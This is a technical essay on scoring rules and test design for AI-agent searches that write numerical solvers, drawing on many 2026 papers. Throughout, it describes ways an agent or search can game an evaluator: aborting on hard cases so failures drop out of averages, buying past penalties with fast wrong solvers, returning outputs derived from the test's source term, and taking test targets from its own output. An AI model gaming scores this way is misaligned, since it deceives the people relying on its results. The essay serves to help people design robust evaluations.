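A has the lower mean error, but B has the lower worst-case error. Someone who runs the solver thousands of times and averages the results may prefer A, while someone who uses it to control a furnace needs B. The 90% quantile also favours A, and it would not change if A's largest error rose from 0.5 to 5,000. If a search selects on this quantile, a solver can fail on one problem in ten with no penalty.

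The worst case has drawbacks too. It depends on a single problem, so a long search may spend all its effort on that problem. Adding problems to the test can raise the worst case but never lower it. In noisy tests, the worst result may also be the unluckiest one.

A geometric mean obscures failures even more than an ordinary mean does. Nine errors of 10^(−8) and one of 0.5 have an ordinary mean of 0.05 and a geometric mean of about 6 × 10^(−8). The AutoNumerics comparison with CodePDE used a geometric mean, which is reasonable when errors span many powers of ten, as long as the failures are reported alongside it.

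### Failed runs that drop out of the average

Solver C has the best mean, quantile and worst case in the table only because it returned no answer for the hard problem. On the other nine, it does no better than A. If the evaluator averages only completed runs, an agent can cut A's mean error from 0.059 to 0.01 by adding a line that stops the program on difficult profiles.

Averages that leave out failed runs are easy to create by accident. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, averages the valid runs for each task and then gives every task equal weight. This keeps the tasks balanced when some records are missing, but a run that is missing because it failed does not lower the average.

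Nayanananda and Xie faced the same difficulty with their long runs. They computed long-run statistics from the data up to two Lyapunov times before each run failed, and excluded runs with less than 20 Lyapunov times of such data. Half the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky runs had failed by 16 Lyapunov times, so most contributed nothing to the statistics. The paper states that the statistics describe only a subset of the runs, and it reports the failures separately. An automatic search given only the statistics would have no information about the failures.

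One remedy is to give every aborted run a fixed penalty, but the size of the penalty affects what agents write. If an abort counts as an error of 1, solver C's mean error becomes 0.109, worse than A's. An agent could then lower that mean by making the solver guess instead of abort, since any guess with an error below 1 scores better. But a scientist would usually prefer an error message to an answer that is wrong by 50%. It is better to report the failure rate separately, distinguish aborted runs from wrong answers, and compare the accuracy of two solvers only on problems that both completed.

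### Damage that an average conceals

Even when every run counts, a good average can hide serious harm to part of the problem set. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) observed this in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, when an agent tried to improve the fire component of a global vegetation model. The original model predicted too much burning in several regions with few fires. The obvious fix was a term that suppressed fire, but it could also suppress fire in places that do burn, such as boreal forests.

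The agent produced a strong and a gentle version of the same fix, with global scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767 respectively. In the boreal regions, the strong version lowered the score by 0.086 and the gentle one by 0.004. A separate monitoring program, which used another copy of the same language model as a judge, rejected the strong version and accepted the gentle one.

Small gains elsewhere can hide such a loss in an average. With 20 equally weighted regions, gains of about 0.01 in 18 of them offset a fall of 0.086 in each of the other two.

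Srinivasan and Paragiri conclude that the global score favors the wrong version. But they also put the difference of 0.0007 within the noise, so their results show only that the score did not reliably separate the two versions, and another run might have reversed their order. This is still a serious fault, because a search that keeps the highest score would have kept the damaging version. The evidence is thin, since they describe it as one clean case and leave open how often their monitor would change an outcome.

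The prompt told the agent to check regional results, but an agent working from that prompt alone still made results worse in the boreal regions. A rule in the evaluator, such as rejecting any candidate that lowers a region's score by more than 0.02, would be more dependable. The regional scores already existed, so the rule would add almost no computing time. However, it would protect only the regions that someone had defined, and results could still get worse in part of a region without lowering its score enough to trigger the rule.

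### Overfitting to channels and hardware

Overfitting to conditions that stay the same in every test does not lower any regional score. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) warns that an evolutionary search may overfit to the evaluator's hardware and channel models, which are statistical descriptions of how radio signals reach a receiver. The paper's system searched for two kinds of algorithm that recover data from distorted radio signals. It scored each candidate by dividing its error rate by that of a reference algorithm at two noise levels and averaging the two ratios. Ratios of 0.3 and 1.5 would average 0.9, which looks like an improvement even though the candidate makes 50% more errors than the reference at one of the levels.

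For one of the two tasks, the search used a single channel model. The researchers then tested the chosen receiver on two others, one with a direct line of sight to the transmitter and one without. On both, it delivered data about as fast as a neural network designed for the same job. This is good evidence that the receiver was not simply overfitted to the model used in the search. But all three models had the same nominal delay spread, which measures how far apart the echoes of a signal arrive, and the same range of user speeds, from 0 to 3 metres per second. The test therefore gives little reason to expect the receiver to work at higher speeds, such as in a moving car.

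In the other task, the measured speedup depended on the hardware. The chosen algorithm ran 66 times faster than a standard method on one NVIDIA machine and 211 times faster on another. Its advantage over the fastest conventional algorithm was much steadier, at about 3.6 and 3.5 times. A speed score from one machine may therefore be a fair guide to only some comparisons.

Aït Aoudia and colleagues suggest adding a second, validation evaluator, used only to detect overfitting so that the search stops refining the affected algorithms. The search would still be selecting on the validation results, though more weakly, so the winning algorithm would need a separate held-out test. More testing would also slow the search, which already spent most of its time running evaluations.

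### Tests that get harder as candidates pass

A fixed set of tests covers only the difficulties its designers foresaw. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that agents should look for ways a claim can fail, because a false claim goes undetected if nobody runs the experiments that would refute it. *Let the Abyss Stare Back* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system called DASES. One agent proposes a candidate, a second designs tests to break it, and a third works out why it failed and suggests a correction. The aim is to find the candidate with the best worst-case result across all legitimate tests.

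The opponent must be limited to legitimate changes because an unrestricted opponent can defeat any program. In the paper's main experiment, a classifier had to recognise shapes such as circles and squares. During training, each shape usually appeared on its own kind of background, so a classifier could do well using the background alone. The testing agent could change the background, contrast or position, but the shape still had to determine the correct answer. The proposing agent could change only the loss function, the formula that training minimises.

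With the standard loss function, accuracy was 94.2% on the original validation images and 43.8% on images with altered backgrounds. It fell to 31.6% when the testing agent added low contrast, outlines and other variations. With the final loss function, accuracy was about the same on the original images, at 93.8%, but was 54.4% on a still harder set. Another round of tests lowered that only to 54.3%.

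The paper's caption labels this sequence of results "predicted", so the figures are better read as an illustration than as firm measurements. The final loss function also did better than the standard one in all 13 comparisons on ordinary image collections, though 12 of the gains were below one percentage point. These gains suggest that the method produced something useful, but they do not show that the harder tests were responsible, since a search of similar length with fixed tests might have found an equally good loss function.

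Changing the tests also changes the meaning of the score. The standard loss function's score dropped by 12 points, although the function had not changed. An archive that mixed scores from before and after the change would favour older candidates scored on easier tests, so the evaluator has to rescore its archive whenever it adds a test.

For the rod, a testing agent might start with sin(πx), then try sin(2πx), a profile with a sudden jump, and a run ten times as long. The program that multiplies every profile by e^(−π²t) would fail the second test, and the solver with r = 0.51 would fail a long run on a fine enough grid. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their final candidate has passed only the tests their system could construct, and that a stronger testing agent might still find one it fails.

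### What a finite number of tests can certify

Tests alone can put a limit on a failure rate. If a program passes n problems drawn at random from the ones scientists care about, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Passing 100 problems puts the rate below 3%, and passing 3,000 puts it below 0.1%. Like the bound in *GAV*, this holds only for a program chosen without using the test problems. If a search tries 10,000 candidates on the same 100 problems, and each has a true failure rate of 5%, about 59 will pass all 100 by chance.

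Even a valid limit on the failure rate does not limit the worst case, because a program can fail badly on a problem so rare that no random sample is likely to include it. To rule this out for infinitely many problems, the evaluator needs information about the program's structure, just as the earlier positivity test needed a limit on the function's slope.

With that knowledge, very few tests can be enough. On the eleven-point grid, nine temperatures can change, so if every step of a solver applies the same linear rule, nine one-step tests, each with a single hot point, reveal the whole rule. The evaluator can then calculate whether any error will grow, whatever the starting profile or length of run. The proof is even shorter for the original solver, because each new temperature is a weighted average of three old ones, with weights r, 1 − 2r and r. When r is at most 1/2, no weight is negative,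 so every temperature stays within the range of the starting profile and the fixed ends.

The tests cannot show that the rule is linear, because a program could treat the nine test profiles correctly and all others differently. Either someone has to read the code, or the task has to restrict candidates to a form that guarantees linearity, for example by letting the agent supply only the weights. That restriction would give the physicist a proof of stability, but it would also exclude many good solvers, including those that refine the grid wherever the temperature changes quickly.

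## Combining several requirements into one score

A physicist wants a solver that is accurate, stable, robust and fast, but a search only requires a way to choose which of two candidates to keep. It helps to know whether any candidate can meet all the requirements before choosing a formula that combines several measurements into one ranking. Mathematicians have proved that no candidate can do so for some classes of solver. Limiting an agent to linear rules makes stability easy to prove, but it can make other requirements impossible to meet.

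### Godunov's theorem

A solver for the transport equation, which moves a profile without changing its shape, should not create new peaks or dips. In the 1950s Sergei Godunov proved that a linear scheme with this property is at most first-order accurate. "Linear" means that each new value is a fixed weighted sum of old ones:

new u_j = Σ c_k u_(j+k)

To prove this, suppose the profile moves ν grid spacings to the right at each step. A constant profile must stay constant, so the weights c_k add up to 1. A sharp jump from 0 to 1 turns into a staircase whose rises are the weights, so a negative weight makes a step down, which creates a new peak or dip. The weights must therefore be zero or positive, so they can be treated as probabilities of k. Second-order accuracy requires k to have mean −ν and mean square ν². Its variance is then ν² − ν² = 0, so all the weight falls on a single k, which is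 possible only if the profile moves a whole number of grid spacings per step.

Two standard schemes show the conflict. If the profile moves half a grid spacing per step, the second-order Lax–Wendroff scheme has weights 0.375, 0.75 and −0.125. At a jump from 1 down to 0, one step produces a value of 1.125. The first-order upwind scheme averages each value with its upstream neighbour, so its values stay between 0 and 1. But under the upwind scheme, a wave with ten grid points per wavelength keeps 37% of its height after travelling one wavelength, compared with 93% under Lax–Wendroff.

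The theorem does not apply to nonlinear schemes, whose weights depend on the profile. A *flux limiter* compares neighbouring slopes, applies a second-order formula where the profile is smooth, and shifts towards a first-order one near a jump. An evaluator can therefore reasonably require both properties unless the task restricts the agent to linear rules. For the heat equation, the two properties do not conflict. Heat spreads, so the variance of k has to be 2r, not zero, and positive weights can achieve that. With r = 1/6, which makes the explicit heat solver fourth-order accurate, every weight is positive.

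### Dahlquist's second barrier

A *linear multistep method* computes the next value from a fixed weighted sum of several earlier values and their rates of change. Such methods have trouble with *stiff* problems, in which some parts of the solution decay much faster than others. On the rod with h = 0.01, the slowest wave decays at a rate of about 10 and the fastest at about 40,000. The fastest wave vanishes almost at once, but because of it, the explicit solver can't take steps longer than 0.00005.

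An *A-stable* method has no such limit. *Numerical Solution of Initial Value Problems* (2024) defines a method as A-stable if its stability region contains the whole left half of the complex plane. This means that a component that decays in the exact solution never grows in the computed one, however long the time step. Germund Dahlquist proved that an A-stable linear multistep method has order at most two. According to *Characterizing Order of Convergence in the Obreshkov Method in Differential-Algebraic Equations* (2021), he also showed that no explicit linear multistep method is A-stable.

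Even among second-order methods, there is a trade-off between accuracy and damping. *Optimized linear multistep methods for stiff problems* (2026) compares the trapezoidal rule, which has the smallest possible error constant, 1/12, with BDF2, a popular method whose constant is 1/3. The trapezoidal rule barely damps the fastest waves. At each step of 0.01 on the rod, it multiplies the fastest wave by −0.99, while BDF2 shrinks it to about 4% of its size. The paper looks for methods that keep both the error constant and what remains of the fastest wave small.

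One way past the barrier is to use a different class of method. Implicit Runge–Kutta methods, which compute several intermediate stages within each step, can be A-stable at any order, but a method with s stages and N unknowns has to solve sN coupled equations at every step. Another way is to relax the stability requirement. Pure diffusion decays without oscillating, so a heat solver needs stability only along the negative real axis, and BDF methods of orders three to six have that. An evaluator that required A-stability would reject them for lacking stability that the rod problem doesn't need.

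### Five rules and three candidates

Suppose an evaluator scores accuracy and speed from 0 to 1. Candidate A is exact but would take a year, so it scores (1, 0). Candidate B is instant but wrong, so it scores (0, 1). Candidate C is mediocre but usable, and scores (0.4, 0.4). The table shows which candidate each common rule selects.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of accuracy and speed | A or B, depending on the weights |
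| Speed, minus w times any shortfall below an accuracy of 0.3 | B if w is below 2, C if it is above |
| Hard gate at an accuracy of 0.3, then speed | C |
| Ranked priorities, accuracy before speed | A |
| Pareto set | All three |

Suppose A scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on speed, B scores 0 on accuracy and 1 on speed, and C scores 0.4 on both. No weighted sum selects C, even though neither A nor B *dominates* it (is at least as good on both counts and better on one). If accuracy has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the totals are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.4 for C. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so A or B always beats C. Changing the weights only switches the choice from B to A as w passes 0.5.

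A weighted sum would be right if scientists could mix candidates. Using A and B half the time each would average (0.5, 0.5), which beats C. Averaging makes sense for quantities that add up over many runs, but alternating between a solver that never finishes and one that is always wrong doesn't produce a usable answer.

Ranked priorities avoid such trades, but a tiny difference in the first score then outweighs everything else. A solver with an error of 0.2900% would beat one with 0.2901% that ran a thousand times faster. Treating errors within 0.01 percentage points of each other as ties would prevent this, but it can make the ranking circular. Suppose three solvers have errors of 0.290%, 0.296% and 0.302%, and each is faster than the one before. The second beats the first on speed, the third beats the second on speed, and the first beats the third on accuracy. Sorting errors into fixed bands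 before comparing them removes the circularity.

A *Pareto set* keeps every candidate that no other dominates and leaves the choice among them to a person. In a search, a program that instantly returns zeros stays in the set permanently, because no candidate is faster and so none can dominate it. Selection also weakens as the number of scores grows. Among 60 candidates with independent random scores, about 5 are undominated on two scores, but about 40 on six.

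### Buying a way past a penalty

A penalty lets the search violate a requirement whenever doing so raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it. Suppose the physicist wants the fastest heat solver with an error of at most 0.3%. The evaluator scores each candidate by its speed relative to the solver with h = 0.05, minus w for every percentage point of error above the limit. Doubling h makes the explicit solver about eight times faster and its error about four times larger.

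| Grid spacing h | Error | Relative speed | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.15% | 8 | 7.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 64 | 60 | 21 |

Only the first solver meets the limit, but with w = 1 both of the others outrank it. Raising w to 10 puts the solver with h = 0.1 behind the first, but the one with h = 0.2 stays ahead until the weight reaches about 15. For a program that returned zeros and ran 10,000 times faster, the weight would have to be about 100. A weight that works on the candidates in a trial run may therefore fail once the search finds a faster program that doesn't meet the limit.

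Google Cloud warns in its AlphaEvolve guide that the search may find candidates that score higher by ignoring a constraint. It recommends raising the penalty substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that violators are invalid regardless of score. A gate in the evaluator that rejects violators is more dependable, because the statement may influence the agent but the evaluator would still give violators high scores.

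Penalties are safe when the smallest violation lowers the score by more than the largest possible gain could raise it. Georgiev and colleagues used such a penalty in a problem about choosing as many whole numbers up to N as possible, subject to a condition on every pair. The score was the fraction of those numbers that were chosen, which is at most 1, minus the number of pairs that broke the condition. A single bad pair therefore brought the score to zero or less, so every positive score belonged to a valid set.

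Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a companion guide, ranks requirements by priority in the same way. For a program that plays matches, it suggests a score equal to the number of matches won plus w times the share of points scored, with w below 1. One extra win then outweighs any difference in the share of points. This works because wins are counted in whole numbers, while errors are not.

For ordinary weighted sums, Google Cloud's guide recommends dividing each measurement by its starting value so that one with a wide range does not dominate the rest. If the search still improves only one sub-score, the guide recommends lowering that sub-score's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right. No number of trial runs would find weights that work for candidates like A, B and C. The guide also suggests starting with a single objective because it is easier to debug, although AlphaEvolve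 can maintain a Pareto set. The guide includes no experiments comparing these choices.

### Gates in a benchmark and in training

*PDEAgent-Bench* requires a solver to pass gates for execution, accuracy and speed, in that order. The speed gate allows up to three times a baseline solver's running time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best single-attempt pass rates, 54.1% with one Python library and 32.3% with deal.II, a C++ library. The models tested are several releases old, but the breakdown of failures shows why separate gates are useful. With deal.II, another 35.1% of Gemini's solvers met the accuracy limit and failed only on time, so about two thirds were accurate enough, which a single pass rate would not show.

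A drawback of the separate limits is that a solver can be nearly ten times less accurate than the baseline and nearly three times slower, yet still pass and count the same as one that beats the baseline on both. That is acceptable in a benchmark that tests whether models can write working solvers at all, but in a search, the score would not reward further improvements once a solver passed.

To give valid programs something to improve, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, put a graded score behind the gate. They trained language models to write solvers and rewarded each program by

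R = V × R_accuracy × R_physics

V is 1 if the program runs and its output has the right shape and contains only finite numbers, and 0 otherwise. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. For a relative error L, the accuracy factor is e^(−L/T), which is the probability of passing a test whose exact tolerance is unknown but averages T. If T were 0.01, errors of 0.1%, 1% and 10% would give accuracy factors of about 0.90, 0.37 and 0.00005.

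The physics factor compares the program's residual with that of the reference solution and penalises any difference, even if the program's residual is smaller. A heat solver that outputs zero everywhere therefore loses points on both factors, despite having a residual of zero.

Multiplying the factors prevents a good result on one from making up for a useless result on the other. Candidate C would score 0.16, and A and B would score zero. Google Cloud advises against products because they can be very sensitive to small changes in a denominator. That warning is sound for ratios such as accuracy divided by running time, but it does not apply to factors between 0 and 1.

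The team tested the graded accuracy factor on a model with 7 billion parameters. When the model was trained on validity alone, a single program passed 58% of the time on the equation families used in training. Adding the accuracy factor raised this to 71% and cut the median error of the best program out of eight from 0.0010 to 0.00062. On ten equations not used in training, the single-program pass rate rose from 3% to 10%, which is still low. This comparison left out the physics factor, so it gives no evidence about whether the residual adds anything.

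### A search for Pareto-optimal solvers

*Multi-agent System for Automatic Discovery of Pareto-optimal Meta-solvers for PDEs* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps its measurements separate instead of combining them into one score. Its agents assemble solvers for the large systems of linear equations that a discretised problem produces. The evaluator measures iterations, arithmetic operations, solving time, error, residual and set-up time. The search sorts candidates into successive Pareto sets and chooses parents from the best set first, favouring those that differ most from their neighbours. A quick acceptance test removes unstable candidates before the full run.

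On a problem about sound waves scattering off an obstacle, 47 of 60 candidate solvers converged. The baseline took 1,025 iterations and 21.2 seconds, while the fastest candidate took 262 iterations and 9.1 seconds. Another candidate needed the fewest iterations, 216, but each one required so much more arithmetic that the solve took about 30 seconds. A search that scored only iteration count would have chosen this candidate, even though it was slower than the baseline.

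On a problem about the bending of a machine part, 48 of 60 candidates converged, and the best one cut the solving time from 8.9 seconds to 2.9. Set-up took another 12 to 15 seconds, so it beats the baseline only for users who solve the system about three or more times. The right weight for set-up time depends on how often the user will solve the system, which is a good reason to report a set of solvers instead of one winner.

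Lee and colleagues compared their team of agents with a single agent, which produced no runnable plan on either problem. They did not run the same team using a weighted sum to select solvers, so the results do not show that Pareto selection found better solvers than a single score would have.

### When a gate leaves nothing to climb

The best argument against hard gates is that a search gets no guidance when every candidate fails. All the candidates in the archive score zero, so the scores don't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Google Cloud makes this point about all coarse scores, which create plateaus where many candidates tie.

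A geometry problem that J. E. Littlewood posed in 1968 shows the difficulty well. He asked how many infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. An evaluator could reject any arrangement with overlaps and count the touching pairs in the rest. But two cylinders a millionth of a unit apart do not touch, so closing a gap from 1 to a millionth would leave the count unchanged. Georgiev and colleagues instead gave AlphaEvolve a continuous loss to minimise. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch exactly when their axes are a distance 2 apart, so the loss was

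Σ (2 − d_ij)²

where d_ij is the distance between the axes of cylinders i and j. Every small movement now changes the score, and the search can pass through arrangements with overlaps on its way to a valid one. Georgiev and colleagues report that this made the search faster and more successful than a count would have been, though they give no figures for the comparison.

AlphaEvolve brought the loss down to about 10^(−23) in two hours with seven cylinders, but never got it below 0.003 with eight. In addition to the continuous score, the evaluator needed a pass/fail requirement that all contacts lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. Without it, the search could have exploited rounding errors, because the distance between two nearly parallel lines is hard to compute accurately.

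A loss of 10^(−23) does not prove that seven cylinders can all touch each other, because a function such as x² + 10^(−23) gets equally close to zero without ever reaching it. In *Seven mutually touching infinite cylinders* (2013), Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai had already proved that such an arrangement exists. They found approximate solutions to a system of 20 equations in 20 unknowns, then used two certification methods to show that exact solutions exist nearby. One of these, the interval Krawczyk method, computes with ranges instead of single numbers and can guarantee that a small box around the approximate solution contains an exact one.

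A loss stuck at 0.003 does not prove that eight cylinders are impossible, since the search may have missed the answer. Kitamura, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved it in *Mutually touching cylinders*. They attached a plus or minus sign to every pair and every triple of cylinders and showed that certain small patterns of signs cannot occur. A computer then checked that every assignment of signs to eight cylinders contains a forbidden pattern, so the maximum is seven for cylinders of equal radius. This result is also formalised in the proof checker Lean. For cylinders of different radii, AlphaEvolve found nine numerically, and Kitamura and colleagues proved that at most ten are possible. Whether ten can be achieved is still open.

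The search used the loss for guidance and a separate mathematical test for acceptance. Scientific software can follow the same division. The guiding score can be approximate and reward partial success because the acceptance test does not depend on it. For the heat solver, an evaluator could score invalid candidates between 0 and 1 according to how nearly they meet the accuracy limit, and valid ones between 1 and 2 according to speed. With a limit of 0.3%, an error of 0.4% might earn 0.75 and an error of 3% might earn 0.1. The score then rewards progress towards validity, and an invalid solver cannot outscore a valid one, however fast it is. However, the search may settle near the first valid solver it finds, so the archive should keep some solvers that narrowly miss the limit as possible parents.

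Some conditions, such as rules against tampering, should remain pass-or-fail. A program that reads half of the hidden answers should not get partial credit for leaving the rest unread.

Gates also do less harm when valid candidates are easy to find. In a problem about packing squares into a larger square, Georgiev and colleagues gave any invalid arrangement a score of minus infinity. AlphaEvolve still matched the best known packings for seven different numbers of squares, although it fell short for some larger numbers. Shrinking the squares always produces a valid packing, so the search always had a valid starting point. Cai and colleagues first trained their models on working solvers, which provided a similar starting point. Before that training, only 17% of the programs from their 7-billion-parameter model ran properly, and most attempts would have earned no reward.

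### Revising the objective during the search

All these rules require knowing at the outset what to measure, but scientists often discover what they left out only when they see the first results. Three recent systems let language models revise the objective during the search. A system that can change its own objective can raise its score by choosing an easier one, so it matters which measurement each system cannot change.

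*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system with an inner loop that optimises candidates and an outer loop that analyses the results and writes new scoring functions. Scientists can take part in planning and analysis, comment only on the analysis, or leave everything to the agents. In a search for antibiotics, a version with fixed objectives raised predicted activity but produced molecules that scored poorly as possible drugs. The full system detected this conflict, identified chemical groups that the body would probably break down quickly, and added scores for metabolic stability and drug-likeness.

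The molecules then did better on evaluations that scientists had chosen. One of these measured drug-likeness, so part of the gain was expected once the system began to optimise something similar. Laboratory tests are stronger evidence because no scoring function can change their outcome. Of 28 molecules that the researchers made, four blocked more than 80% of bacterial growth at the test concentration when combined with a compound that makes the bacteria easier to penetrate. One of the four showed minimal toxicity to human cells. This is a respectable start for a drug search, but SAGA designed all 28 molecules, so the tests do not show that fixed objectives would have produced worse drugs.

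Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, combine many imperfect objectives by weighted vote. They collected 42 objectives, most of them written by a language model, for judging programs that solve 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle with many true-or-false variables. Each objective ranks all the programs, and rankings that tend to agree with the others get more weight. One objective, supplied by an expert, extrapolated from small puzzles to large ones. It ranked a program called design 247 second, although the program had been tested on puzzles with at most 320 variables, while the combined vote ranked it 172nd.

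The paper acknowledges that agreement among objectives is a weak guarantee that they are sound. Suppose three objectives share a flaw, two are sound, and the rankings have a correlation of 0.9 within each group and zero between the groups. The method weights each objective by its median correlation with the other four, so the flawed ones get a weight of 0.45 and the sound ones get zero. A supervising agent can adjust the weights, but it runs on the same language model that wrote most of the objectives and may miss the same flaws.

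The researchers therefore compared their searches by a fixed measure that they had chosen themselves, the largest puzzle size at which a program solves more than half of 100 puzzles within a set budget. The voting system reached 1,280 variables. The expert's objective, left unchanged, reached 2,560 in one run and 640 in another. There were too few runs to show which approach is better, but the results don't support the idea that a revised objective must beat a good fixed one.

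*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) imposes the strictest limit on what a revised objective can do. It is for problems where a proper evaluation takes hours or days. Language models write quick approximate evaluators, which are used only to choose which candidates get a proper evaluation. A candidate must pass the proper evaluation to enter the archive of parents. The system keeps refitting the approximate evaluators to the latest results, and occasionally bypasses them and sends a candidate straight to proper evaluation, in case they all share a mistake.

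A test on a fluorescent protein shows why the refitting is needed. When the researchers froze an approximate evaluator and searched against it, the evaluator's scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness of the selected proteins fell to about 2.9. Across five engineering tasks with three runs each, Janus needed on average 59% fewer proper evaluations (range 17% to 83%) to reach 99% of the improvement made by a search without approximate evaluators. On three of the tasks, Liu and colleagues also checked the revised evaluators against 40 later candidates not used to fit them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top three, the scores rose from 0.69 to 0.97, from 0 to 0.69 and from 0.61 to 0.92.

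That check is a good condition for accepting any revised objective. The new objective should predict the fixed measurement better than the old one did, on new candidates from the region the search has now reached. The check doesn't test whether the fixed measurement matches reality. In all five engineering tasks, the proper evaluation was a computer simulation of a battery, a network, an optical device, a chemical reactor or a supply chain. If the battery simulation left out a way that real batteries fail, Janus would keep revising its evaluators to agree with the simulation, and nothing would steer the search away from batteries that fail that way.

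## Test problems with known answers

To measure accuracy, an evaluator needs problems with known exact answers. Textbooks have plenty for the heat equation but few for nonlinear equations, and those few seldom resemble what scientists compute. The *method of manufactured solutions* gets around this shortage. Someone chooses the answer first, then works out which problem it solves.

### A manufactured solution for the rod

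Add a heat source f(x, t) to the rod, so that the equation becomes

∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x² + f

Now choose an answer, such as u = e^(−t) sin(πx). Its time derivative is −e^(−t) sin(πx), and its second derivative in space is −π² e^(−t) sin(πx). The source that makes u an exact solution is the difference between the two:

f = (π² − 1) e^(−t) sin(πx)

The evaluator gives the solver this f, the starting profile sin(πx) and end temperatures of zero, but not u. The explicit solver adds Δt·f at each step and otherwise works as before. The evaluator compares the output with u on several grids. The table shows the relative errors at t = 0.1, with a time step of 0.4h², for the original solver and two that an agent tuned.

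| Grid spacing h | Original solver | Conductivity 1.1% too low | Conductivity correction that shrinks with h² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53% | 1.26% | 1.26% |
| 0.05 | 0.13% | 0.86% | 0.31% |
| 0.025 | 0.033% | 0.76% | 0.078% |

The original solver's error falls fourfold each time h is halved, as it should for a second-order method. The solver with low conductivity was about 30 times more accurate than the original on the unheated rod at h = 0.1, but on the heated rod it is worse on every grid, and its error levels off at 0.72%. The solver in the last column converges, so it would pass a refinement study, but its error is about 2.4 times the original's on every grid. The agent tuned its correction to a hump that decays freely, and the heated hump decays much more slowly.

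Coding errors usually show up even more clearly. A solver that subtracts f instead of adding it has an error of about 118% on all three grids.

A manufactured solution tests only the parts of the program that it uses. Since this one is zero at both ends, a solver that ignores its input end temperatures would still pass. Choosing u = e^(−t)(x + sin(πx)) would expose the fault, because the temperature at the right-hand end is then e^(−t).

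An agent could also exploit this example. The source f is always π² − 1 (about 8.87) times the answer, so a program that returns f/(π² − 1) gets a perfect score without solving the equation. A sum of several waves that decay at different rates would avoid this.

No manufactured solution can show that the scientist chose the wrong equation. If a real rod loses heat through its sides, its equation needs an extra term. A solver that omits this term will still pass every manufactured problem built from the same incomplete equation. Finding the mistake requires measurements of real rods.

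### Why a program can converge to the wrong equation

In *spectroxide*, Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma (2026) describe a physics program that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote under their supervision. The program has roughly 12,000 lines and calculates how energy released in the early universe would distort the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background. In one refinement test, they compared runs on coarser grids with a run of the same program on 8,000 grid points and found the expected second-order convergence. They point out that this kind of test does not detect a mistake in the differential equations themselves, which is why the solver with low conductivity would also pass it.

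They therefore manufactured a solution too. They chose a bump in the spectrum whose height oscillates slowly, substituted it into the evolution equation, and gave the program the remainder as a source term.

This kind of test could have caught a bug from the program's development. Radiation in equilibrium with matter has n = 1/(e^x − 1) photons per state, where x is the photon energy divided by the temperature. The net rate of emission and absorption should be proportional to 1 − n(e^x − 1), which is zero at equilibrium because the two balance. The agent wrote 1 − n instead, so one of the program's main outputs was 0.66 when it should have been about 1.16. In a test with a manufactured source derived from the correct equation, the program would have had an error that no refinement could remove.

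The manufactured source must not be computed with the code under test. Another bug made the rate of bremsstrahlung, the light that electrons emit when ions deflect them, about 10^11 times too small. If the source had used the program's own routine for that rate, the same error would have appeared on both sides of the comparison and cancelled.

The bug passed 375 of the ordinary tests for a similar reason. The agent had taken every relevant target value from the program's own output. Baker and colleagues now require each target to have an independent source, such as a published value, an analytic limit or a check of units. A units check would have caught this bug, since the rate should have been a pure number but the faulty rate had units of volume.

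Tests can also be too coarse to detect a bug. One bug removed the slight cooling of electrons caused by the universe's expansion. The cooling changes the spectrum by only a few parts in a billion, while the tests injected energy at about one part in 100,000. A run with no injected energy would have isolated the effect, because the cooling would then be the main source of distortion.

### Conservation, symmetry, limits and patches

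Some checks need no exact solution. If both ends of the rod are insulated, the total heat must stay constant. If the starting profile is reversed left to right, the output must reverse too. Limiting cases have simple answers. With zero conductivity and no source, the profile never changes. With a constant source of 1 and ends held at zero, the profile settles to x(1 − x)/2.

These checks need little computing time, but many wrong programs pass them. For example, a program that returns its starting profile unchanged conserves heat and respects the mirror symmetry. In spectroxide, the agent once returned the energy of absorbed photons to the spectrum as a plain temperature shift, when that energy should have heated the electrons first. This conserved energy but gave the spectrum the wrong shape. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026)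 lists nine such checks for physics students and warns that they limit the errors that can go undetected but do not rule them all out.

A *patch test* checks that a solver reproduces a very simple solution exactly on an irregular mesh. For the rod, the test can hold the ends at temperatures 0 and 1 and start from the profile u = x. Nothing should change, because a straight line has no curvature. A solver that applies the equal-spacing formula would pass on an even grid. But if neighbouring grid points are at 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the solver uses the average spacing of 0.15, it calculates a curvature of (0.3 − 0.2 + 0)/0.15² = 4.4 and heats a point whose temperature should stay at 0.1.

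### Faulty programs that the tests must reject

Designers can check a test suite by running it on programs they know to be wrong. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a benchmark for the finite element method, which divides a structure into small pieces and combines their equations. In each of the 33 tasks, a language model must write a function and, separately, tests of that function. A test counts only if it passes the reference program and fails every faulty program supplied with the task. The faults include swapped quantities, wrong signs, missing physical terms and a function that returns random numbers.

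One task asks for a beam's stiffness matrix, which relates the forces on the beam to how far it moves. The faulty version swaps the beam's resistance to bending in its two sideways directions. The swapped matrix is still symmetric, so it passes a symmetry check. Comparing the deflection under a load with the textbook formula exposes the swap, but only if the two resistances differ. Tests that used only round beams would miss the fault, because a round beam resists bending equally in both directions. In the benchmark's own test the resistances are 0.04 and 0.06, so one deflection comes out a third too small.

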